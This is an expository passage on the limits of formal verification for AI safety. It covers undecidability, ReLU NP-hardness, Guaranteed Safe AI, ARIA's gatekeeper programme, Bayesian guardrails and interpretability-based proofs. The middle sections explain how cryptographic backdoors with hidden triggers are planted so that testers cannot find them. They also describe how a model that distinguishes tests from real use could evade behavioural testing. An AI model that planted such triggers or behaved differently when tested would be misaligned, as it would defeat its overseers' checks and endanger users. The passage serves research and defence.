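At 15 m/s, with 50 m of clear road and a delay of half a second, the braking vehicle fails to stop in time if friction is below about 0.27. With a kilometre of clear road, it still fails at a friction of 0.011. At a walking pace of 1 m/s, with 50 m clear, it fails at 0.001. Some level of friction is too low for any speed and distance, so if friction can take any positive value, only a vehicle that never moves is safe, and only if nothing such as a landslide can push it into an obstacle.

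The properties that can still be verified are those the system enforces by itself. For example, the vehicle's software can limit its speed requests to 15 m/s and request full braking within half a second of a signal from the obstacle sensor. These properties hold on any road because they concern only the software's outputs, though they assume that the processor executes instructions correctly. They prevent collisions only if the road has enough friction and the sensor works.

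### Rice's theorem

Even with fixed assumptions about the environment, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it is safe. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that the same is true of any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as the property depends on what programs do and not on how they are written.

No verifier can determine, for every program, whether it ever sends the command "release the brakes", because such a verifier could also determine whether any program eventually finishes. For any program Q, an engineer could write a program R that simulates Q and sends the command only if Q finishes. The verifier's answer about R would then show whether Q finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. If one existed, somebody could write a program that runs the procedure on itself and does the opposite, looping forever if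 the answer is "finishes" and stopping if it is "runs forever".

If a proof system proves only true statements and a computer can list its proofs, then some safe programs have no proof of safety in that system. Suppose every safe program had one. A computer could then search for a proof of safety and a violating run at the same time, and one of the two searches would always succeed. This would decide the safety of every program, which no algorithm can do.

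Neither result prevents engineers from proving that a particular program is safe, as Claude did for 239 fuzz-test entry points. Programmers can also make software easier to verify, for example by giving every loop a fixed maximum number of iterations. A sound verifier such as Boogie avoids the impossible task by rejecting some correct programs.

Real computers have finite memory, so a verifier could in principle check every state. In practice there are too many, since a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states. One pass through a neural network is easier to analyse, because it always takes the same number of steps. But verifying an AI agent that writes and runs its own programs again requires verifying arbitrary programs.

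### Why ReLU networks are hard to verify

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. A simplified version of the translation into a network works like this:

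1. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false.
2. For each input x, compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1). In this range, the result is 0 only when x is exactly 0 or 1.
3. For each clause, compute a number that is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. For "A or not B or C", this is 1 − ReLU(b − a − c).
4. Call the output unsafe if every result from step 2 is 0 and every result from step 3 is 1.

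The network has an unsafe output exactly when some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies the formula. A fast, complete verifier for ReLU networks would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every other problem in NP.

NP-completeness also requires that a proposed counterexample be easy to check, and the original proof of this part had a gap. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, point out that a computer cannot guess a real number unless the length of its written form is limited. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), an expanded version of their paper, contains a direct proof of the missing limit. Another way to close the gap is to guess which neurons output zero. The network is then linear, and a standard algorithm can quickly find a suitable input if one exists.

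Sälzer and Lange also proved that verification is still NP-hard for networks with just one layer and for simple requirements, so a simpler design does not necessarily make verification easy. However, NP-hardness concerns the hardest networks of a given size, and α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the problems in the 2026 competition. Verification time can still rise abruptly. If a verifier had to check every case at a billion per second, it would need 37 years for 60 undecided neurons and 37,000 years for 70.

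### The refuted hypothesis

NP-completeness does not determine how long the hardest cases take, so researchers have often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999. Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ time on the hardest formulas with n variables. Under the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), as clauses get longer, no algorithm does substantially better than trying all 2ⁿ assignments.

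In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted both. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by Lance Fortnow, gives the new running time, apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, as

*2 to the power O(n · log log n / √(log n)).*

The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, which ETH ruled out. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate refutation, found by an internal Claude model. Both results have proofs in Lean. According to Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026), a simpler refutation followed a month later.

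Many lower bounds assumed one of the two hypotheses. For example, ETH implied that finding k mutually connected points in a network of n points takes time roughly nᵏ, so the obvious method is close to the best possible. Through the translation from 3-SAT, it also implied that verifying the hardest ReLU networks takes time exponential in the number of neurons. These conclusions no longer have that support, but as Fortnow notes, they may still be true.

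NP-completeness does not depend on ETH, so the result for ReLU networks and the results on default logic still stand. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem in NP can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the input, remains open. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, still treated it as unsolved in late November. Five days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. If P equals NP, some polynomial-time algorithm can verify every ReLU network, though it might be too slow to use.

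The refutation has not made verification faster in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every combination unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT also doesn't automatically speed up other problems. Fortnow explains that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The same is probably true of verifying neural networks, because expressing each neuron's arithmetic takes many true-or-false variables.

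### Systems that no test can tell apart

Testing has a limit that faster computers would not remove. Suppose that systems A and B behave identically except in one condition that testers cannot produce, such as ten million vehicles exchanging data at once, and that only B is dangerous in that condition. The first test gives the same result for both systems, so the testers choose the same second test, and so on. However many tests they run and however they choose them, A and B receive the same verdict, so they cannot reject B without also rejecting A. A model that always distinguished tests from real use would create the same problem, even if nobody had designed it to.

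This argument applies only to tests of behaviour. Someone who reads the code of both systems may notice the difference, unless the developer has hidden it.

### Hidden triggers

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a developer can plant a backdoor, or hidden mechanism, in a model. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company's backdoor makes the classifier approve any application after a tiny change, such as different final digits in the loan amount. The company could then sell these changes to applicants.

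The simplest version uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The company adds a signature check to the classifier and treats part of each application as a possible signature of the rest. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's usual decision and approves the loan. Testers without the key cannot realistically find an application that triggers it. If they had to guess a 128-bit code, making a billion guesses a second for the age of the universe would give them about a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding it.

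An expert who examined the classifier's weights might notice the signature check, so Goldwasser and colleagues give two more constructions, both for networks with one hidden layer. In these, the company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

| Construction | Who cannot detect it | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check added to any classifier | Testers who can only run the model | One-way functions exist: some calculations are easy to do but hard to reverse |
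| Network of cosine neurons | Inspectors who have every weight and the training data | Finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, is hard |
| Network of ReLU neurons | The same | Finding a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network is hard (the "planted clique" problem) |

The last two constructions also limit what a verifier can prove. Suppose the honest training method always produces classifiers whose answers no tiny change to the input can alter. A sound verifier would never certify a backdoored copy. If it also often certified the honest classifiers, it could be used to detect backdoors, which no efficient method can do. Any fast, sound verifier must therefore leave nearly all the honest classifiers undecided too, unless it has information beyond the finished network.

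### Whether the assumptions still hold

The refutation of ETH does not contradict these assumptions. They require only that an attack take more than polynomial time, and the new algorithm for 3-SAT takes far longer than polynomial time. A proof that P equals NP would disprove them.

The lattice assumption faced a more direct challenge in November 2026, when Anthropic released new results on lattice cryptography. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, explains that the main result is a quantum attack on lattices with a special algebraic structure, which some encryption standards use. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for relying on them. The cosine construction relies on problems on arbitrary lattices being hard, so the new attack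 does not undermine it. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that even against the structured standards, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. The panel's statement does not cover the planted clique problem, which is a separate assumption.

Some backdoors do not depend on such assumptions. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents backdoors that no detector can find, however much computing power it has. It also notes that other researchers have extended cryptographic backdoors to language models, but that their constructions remain far from practical.

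### Controlling the training

If the danger comes from a dishonest developer, the customer can try to control the training by supplying the data and the random numbers and requiring a cryptographic proof that the developer ran the agreed method. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this suitable when the developer only provides computing power. This approach is much harder when the customer also depends on the developer's expertise to choose the method. The proof also takes considerably more computation than the training alone.

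An attacker who can only insert mislabelled examples into the training data is easier to counter. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such an attacker cannot install a trigger rule that is cryptographically hard to recover. If a model can learn the rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too by repeating the training. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a rule based on one secret position in the text became easier to install and to recover at the same time. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, both the attack and the recovery stayed at chance.

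The defender still needs examples of inputs that set off the trigger, and there may be none before an attack. Kaneko's proof also doesn't cover an attacker who changes the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers.

### Removing a trigger without finding it

Retraining a model a little after delivery may not destroy a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a developer can rewrite any network so that it gives the same outputs as before but standard training no longer changes it.

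Another option is randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to copies of each input and takes a majority vote of the classifier's answers. This works if the noise is much larger than the change that activates the trigger. An attacker who knows the noise level can choose a bigger change, and enough noise to counter that may make the classifier useless. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) add in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that an attacker can corrupt the answers to all the inputs near a chosen one, so that the majority vote is wrong.

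Their alternative is to run the model on different inputs and calculate the answer from its outputs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, keeping only the remainder after division by n, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, which cancels u. Each of the three calculations has a 15% chance of being wrong, so the answer is right at least 55% of the time, and a majority vote over many choices of u is almost always right. A trigger tied to the exact pair x and y would rarely affect the result.

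The method works because addition has a known structure. Goldwasser and colleagues extend it to cases where the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or a type of function that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody has such a formula for deciding whether a text is harmful.

Restricting the model's structure can also help. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse an attacker whose method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. With limited computing power, defending against this attacker can be easier than learning the correct function from scratch, but it is impossible if the permitted models are rich enough to support obfuscation, which means scrambling a program so that nobody can work out how it operates. Developers could therefore use a more restricted kind of model or supply a proof of safety. An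 honest developer may be able to produce such a proof, while no valid proof can exist for a model with a dangerous trigger. Developers do not yet know how to write such a proof for large language models.

### Incompleteness and Kolmogorov complexity

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues for a limit that would apply even to individual actions. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, while a million random bits usually have a complexity of about a million. Hasan encodes an input, the system's output and a safety policy as one string x, and writes P(x) for the claim that the output complies with the policy. The theorem concerns any proof system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list. For all sufficiently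 large n, such a system cannot prove any statement of the form

*P(x) and K(x) > n.*

If it could, a program could list all the proofs until it found one for such a statement, then print the x in that statement. The program would need to contain little more than the number n, which takes about log n bits to write down, so for large n it would be much shorter than n bits. Yet it would print a string that no program of n bits or fewer can print.

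This proof never uses the policy. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that proof systems cannot prove "K(x) > n" for large n, so any statement that combines it with another claim is also unprovable. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant action above a given complexity. That does not follow, because a verifier only has to prove P(x). Suppose the input is a camera image of a million random bits, the output is a speed of 12 m/s and the policy is never to exceed 15 m/s. The verifier cannot prove that the image is complex, but it can prove compliance by checking that 12 is less than 15. More generally, if a computer can check the policy for a single action, every compliant action has a proof, namely the record of that check.

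Hasan's own proposal would attach a proof of P(x) to each action, and a checker would accept the action only if the proof was valid. The proposal therefore depends on such proofs existing for complex actions, which are the cases that motivated it. Real incompleteness can arise when a policy covers everything a program might ever do, leaving some safe programs without a proof.

Proofs for individual actions could still be useful, because a system may be too complicated to verify as a whole even when each of its actions is easy to check. But the checker has only the system's record of the environment, so an action with a valid proof can still be unsafe if that record is wrong. The system also needs a fallback for when no proof arrives in time.

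## Proposals for worst-case guarantees on advanced AI

A checker that approves an AI system's actions one at a time needs a model of what each action would do. If the system gives medical advice or runs laboratory equipment, the model has to describe people, chemicals and machines as well as software. Researchers have proposed several ways to build such models and some ways to get guarantees without them.

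### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts. A *world model* describes how the AI system's outputs affect the outside world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

The guarantee covers every condition that the world model allows. Engineers, scientists or other AI systems write this model. Dalrymple and colleagues want the public to help decide how much risk the specification should allow. For a driverless car, the world model would be a set of driving scenarios, with models of the weather and other road users, and the specification would be a ranked list of rules. Monitors would check the model's assumptions on the road, and a backup controller would follow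 a shorter list of rules under weaker assumptions.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The three scales are separate, so level 5 in one column does not correspond to level 5 in another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
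| 1 | A learned simulator that nobody can interpret | The intuitions of a pool of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI system | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models fully audited by experts | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Sound simplifications of the laws of physics, with proofs | Logical rules that use learned concepts | Automated search using only inputs and outputs |
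| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by people | Automated search that also uses internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, starting with the most suspicious inputs |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a bound on how much remains uncovered |
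| 9 | – | – | A sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They think strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above, but automated red-teaming reaches only level 4 or 5. The top level for world models has limited use because it requires a property to hold in every possible world, and few useful properties do, as the braking vehicle example showed. Engineers can mix levels, for example by using a strict model of a robot's sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

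### Modelling people and biology

Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, observes that the proposal goes far beyond the models that structural engineers use to estimate the forces on a bridge. Steel has a few properties that engineers can measure well. A proof that an AI system's advice will not harm anyone would need a model of human bodies and decisions, and nobody has an adequate model of either.

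Dalrymple and colleagues also use bridges as an example, but draw a more hopeful conclusion. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Engineers achieved this with approximate models and generous safety margins, so the example is good evidence that models improve safety but does little to show that they can support proofs about the physical world.

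Even a perfect theory of physics would leave the starting conditions uncertain. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. If the admissible conditions include every possible patient, penicillin cannot be verified as safe, because some people are severely allergic to it. Narrowing the conditions would require measurements of each patient.

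One reply is to use a conservative world model, which lists everything a person might do rather than predicting what they will do. The verifier must then prove the property for every action on the list. This requires no theory of human behaviour, but a longer list leaves fewer acceptable plans. For example, if the list includes pedestrians stepping in front of a car at any moment, the only acceptable plans are those that keep the car stationary.

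Another reply is to include the model's own errors in the guarantee. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The property then holds in the real world with probability at least

*(1 − ε)ⁿ.*

If ε is one in 10,000, this gives 99% for 100 steps but only 37% for 10,000. Somebody also has to justify the value of ε, which is hard when the system will face conditions that nobody has observed.

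Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This does not follow, because the system needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, whereas a verifier must bound the results of every plan the system might choose. The system's knowledge may also be spread across weights that nobody can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit.

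Their most convincing reply is to start with narrow tasks. They suggest computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in permitted places, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. The proof for a synthesiser would cover every order the machine could receive. It would rely on a list of forbidden sequences instead of a model of the human body, so it would not cover a pathogen missing from the list.

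The guarantee would also not hold if someone replaced the machine's controller. Attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want proofs that extend down to the hardware, and sensors that erase their secret keys if anyone tampers with them.

### Specifying harm

Even with a perfect world model, engineers would still have to define harm. Whether a chatbot's advice harms someone can depend on many facts about that person's life, and people disagree about borderline cases. Engineers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network.

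They could also use a substitute that is easier to measure, such as the number of complaints. A powerful AI system might reduce complaints by making it harder to complain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people or machines optimise for it.

The behaviour of a whole system is sometimes easier to specify than that of its parts. For example, nobody can define exactly which camera images contain a pedestrian, but "the car does not hit a pedestrian" is much easier to define. Engineers can also choose a conservative specification, which rules out all the harmful outcomes along with many harmless ones.

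Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two candidates conflict. However, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, finds that automatic translations from ordinary language into formal specifications usually have correct syntax but often have the wrong meaning.

The review also finds that runtime monitoring is the only approach in production use, though its guarantees cover only the next step or next few steps. In one study of agents that handle transactions, blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably ensure that the agents completed the task safely. For example, an agent stopped halfway through a transfer might leave an account in the wrong state.

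AI has made more progress with proofs. Omohundro, one of the researchers behind the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, predicted that AI systems would soon produce software with safety proofs quickly and cheaply. The proofs for 123 libraries that Anthropic announced in October 2026 confirm this prediction for some properties of compiled software. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes a language model as a "tireless, fallible generator of candidates" for a rigorous checker, but recommends special care when AI writes both the specification and the proof.

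*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* notes that proofs do not connect the specification to the world, so making proofs easy to produce does not resolve Dickson's objection about people and biology.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as director. Its original aim, restated in an April 2025 call for proposals (ARIA, 2025), was to show how to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that identifies and reduces the safety risks of other AI agents. The programme's founders hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind such gatekeepers.

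The programme has since dropped much of this plan. It had set aside £18 million for teams to train AI models for the gatekeeper workflow, but redirected the money to software tools. In a November interview with ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said the programme would probably have selected no teams, because many of the necessary abilities were likely to appear in ordinary AI models anyway.

Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as the programme's director, adds in its revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme also cancelled a planned funding round for physical systems controlled by computers. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the round was meant to demonstrate a safer way to release AI than general-purpose chat. This aim depended on the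 possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, but events had shown that they would.

So far, the programme has produced mathematical models and parts of a toolkit, but no working gatekeeper for advanced AI. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, then built a library and mathematical models of the processes involved. Other teams are developing an open-source toolkit, and Ammann wants large numbers of AI agents to produce verified software with it. The toolkit's planned database can reject entries without a valid proof.

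The toolkit is also meant to support *certificates*, which are hard to find but much easier to check. For the two-wheeled robot described earlier, the range of tilts up to 3 degrees is a certificate. A checker only has to confirm that no admissible gust can force the robot out of that range. For a power grid, a neural network might learn a function that serves the same purpose.

The guarantees will cover the conditions in whatever model the toolkit's users write. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so the programme is funding ways for people to inspect them. It also plans runtime monitors that compare observations with the model.

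In 2026, the programme invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. A US military research programme called HACMS is a good precedent, because its verified components withstood sustained red-teaming on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. The new aim is more achievable than the old one, but it protects less directly against an AI system that makes harmful decisions. The current programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann still lists the speed of expansion beyond cybersecurity as an open question.

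### Securing the computers that run AI

Formal verification can also protect the computers that train and run AI models. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks it ninth in importance. Engineers might prove that an AI agent can reach only approved systems, or that no more than a fixed amount of data can leave a data centre. Such a proof would cover every sequence of commands that the engineers' model of the computers allows. Keystone, a project with funding from Safeguarded AI's 2026 call, aims to produce machine-checked guarantees for the software that runs language models.

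*Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* argues that proofs can block attacks that nobody anticipated. This is an advantage over testing, but, as with Signal's encryption, the proofs cover only attacks that the formal model can represent.

In June 2026, Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving published a survey of formal-methods experts on this topic. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) states the central question as whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. This is narrower than asking whether anyone can verify an AI model's behaviour. A secure data centre can keep intruders away from a model and the model off the internet, but it cannot make the model's advice safe.

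### The worst plausible hypothesis

When an AI system learns its world model from data, several models may fit. Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that uses Bayesian learning to update the probability of each model as data arrive. It judges each action by the most pessimistic model that is still plausible.

Let D be the data so far, x a proposed action and i* the true hypothesis, which nobody knows. Let S be the set of hypotheses that remain plausible. The bound is

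*P(harm | D, x, i\*) ≤ max over i in S of P(harm | D, x, i).*

A simple version of S contains every hypothesis whose probability, given the data, is at least α (alpha). The bound then holds with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action, if

*α < δ · P(i\*),*

where P(i\*) is the probability that the true hypothesis had before any data arrived.

The condition works because the data are unlikely to make the true hypothesis, i\*, look very improbable. If the data come from i\*, new observations are never expected to increase 1/P(i\*| D). Any positive quantity with this property has at most a δ chance of ever exceeding 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the probability of i\* never falls below δ times its starting value. Since α is lower than that, i\* stays in S, and the highest estimate of harm in S is at least as high as the estimate from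 i\*.

Suppose an AI system proposes to raise the temperature of a chemical reactor. Three hypotheses about the reactor were equally likely at first, and the data have changed their probabilities:

| Hypothesis | Probability given the data | Chance of harm if true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.098 | 2% |
| C | 0.002 | 60% |

Averaging over the hypotheses gives a 0.4% chance of harm. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and α must be below 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.017. Setting α to 0.01 excludes hypothesis C and gives a bound of 2%. Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that needs no threshold. To get this bound, each hypothesis's probability is multiplied by the chance of harm under it, and the largest product is divided by δ·P(i\*). In this example, the result is about 12%.

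The method becomes more cautious as the number of hypotheses grows. If these three were among 10,000 equally likely hypotheses, α would have to be below 0.000005. Hypothesis C would then remain in S, and the bound would be at least 60%. A guardrail that used this bound might block nearly every useful action.

Whoever chooses the hypotheses and their starting probabilities defines the set, and the data then narrow it. The theorem assumes that one hypothesis is exactly true and requires a lower limit on P(i\*), although nobody knows which hypothesis is true. These assumptions are plausible for a simple machine but much harder to defend for a city or an economy.

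Exact Bayesian learning is also too slow for large problems. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate it, but the bound does not account for the networks' errors. The 2024 work is mainly mathematical. In 2025, Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop AI that could act as this kind of guardrail.

### Infra-Bayesian decision theory

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, does not require any hypothesis to describe the whole world. Each hypothesis is a set of environments. For a set C and a measure of success U, the agent chooses the policy π that achieves

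*max over π of min over e in C of E[U | π, e].*

It chooses the policy with the best expected result in the worst environment. This resembles a robust Markov decision process, but the sets can describe environments with any kind of history, not just those with a known list of states.

Suppose a delivery agent knows that a motorway is open on even-numbered days but knows nothing about odd-numbered days. Its set contains every environment in which the motorway is open on even-numbered days, however complicated the pattern of closures on odd-numbered days. A delivery earns 10 if the agent takes the motorway and it is open, 0 if the agent takes it and it is closed, and 6 if the agent takes a slower road that is always open. Using the motorway every day guarantees an average of 5, because it could be closed on every odd-numbered day. Using it on even-numbered days and the slower road on odd-numbered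 days guarantees 8, so the agent chooses that plan. An ordinary Bayesian agent would need a probability for every pattern of closures.

Updating on evidence is more complicated than in ordinary Bayesian reasoning. If the agent discarded the environments that the evidence contradicts and then looked for the new worst case, it might abandon a plan that was best when judged from the start. Under the theory, the agent avoids this by also keeping track of what the plan would have earned if events had gone differently.

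The designer supplies the hypotheses, and the agent can learn which of them hold. The guarantee fails if the real world lies outside all the sets, but this is less likely than if the hypotheses had to be exactly right. So far, the theory has produced theorems about learning, including Kosoy's 2024 results for agents that choose repeatedly among uncertain options, but nobody has used it to guarantee the behaviour of a large AI system.

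### Compact proofs

Some researchers try to derive guarantees from a model's internal mechanism. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies tiny transformers that find the largest number in a short list. A brute-force proof runs the network on every possible input. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs, and each extra number in the list multiplies that count by 64.

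A shorter proof uses an explanation of how the network works. The network's single layer attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. For each possible largest number, the proof bounds how much the smaller numbers can interfere, so it can cover many inputs at once.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and tested them on 151 networks trained from different random initial weights. Shorter proofs generally required a better understanding of the network's mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds on accuracy. Short proofs tended to guarantee a lower accuracy than brute force did.

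The main obstacle was small, apparently random errors in the weights that no explanation covered. Many of these errors cancel out, but a short proof cannot establish this, so its bounds must allow for all of them pushing the output in the worst direction. The bounds therefore loosen as the errors accumulate, and larger networks have more layers in which this can happen.

The proof covers every input in a set the researchers choose, but it guarantees only an overall accuracy. A guaranteed accuracy of 95% on this task would still allow about 840,000 wrong answers. Verifying a safety property in the worst case would require a proof that no input causes a violation.

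Later in 2024, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues used a similar approach on part of a small network that adds numbers and takes the remainder after division by a fixed number. They found that the neurons in that part approximate an integral, much as a set of rectangles approximates the area under a curve. This explanation let them bound the part's output without checking every input. Agrawal and Gross also worked on Anthropic's proofs for software libraries.

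### Low-probability estimation

Proofs about large networks may remain too long to find, so other researchers try to estimate how often a model would fail. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton study small transformers with one, two or four layers and roughly 3 to 13 million parameters, excluding the parts that convert between words and numbers. They estimate how often a particular word fragment will be the model's top prediction for what comes next when the input comes from a specified random distribution.

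The target events had probabilities between about one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured these by running the models on more than four billion inputs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. With that budget, ordinary random sampling would almost certainly miss a one-in-a-billion event. They tested two other approaches:

- *Importance sampling* makes the event more common by favouring inputs that are likely to cause it, then corrects for the change. If an input becomes 1,000 times as likely, it counts for only a thousandth as much in the estimate.
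- *Activation extrapolation* fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activity. In one version, the program splits the activity into two parts that it treats as independent, then recombines the parts from different inputs. The 65,536 runs then provide more than four billion combinations.

Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling gave the best estimates. But it has to find inputs that cause the event, so it would probably miss a trigger that no practical search can find. Activation extrapolation might detect such a trigger from the model's internal structure, which is one reason Wu and Hilton think the method is worth developing.

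The analyst supplies the input distribution, and the resulting estimate comes with no proof that the true probability is lower, so it is weaker than a worst-case guarantee. Developers could still use such estimates during training to reduce a model's risk of rare but catastrophic behaviour, if the method worked on large models and they could define catastrophic behaviour precisely.

Progress towards applying this work to large models has been slow. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center, the organisation behind the work, released a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters as test cases for methods that explain a network's behaviour. The largest network its researchers believed they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. They could not fully explain another, with 432 parameters, despite substantial effort.
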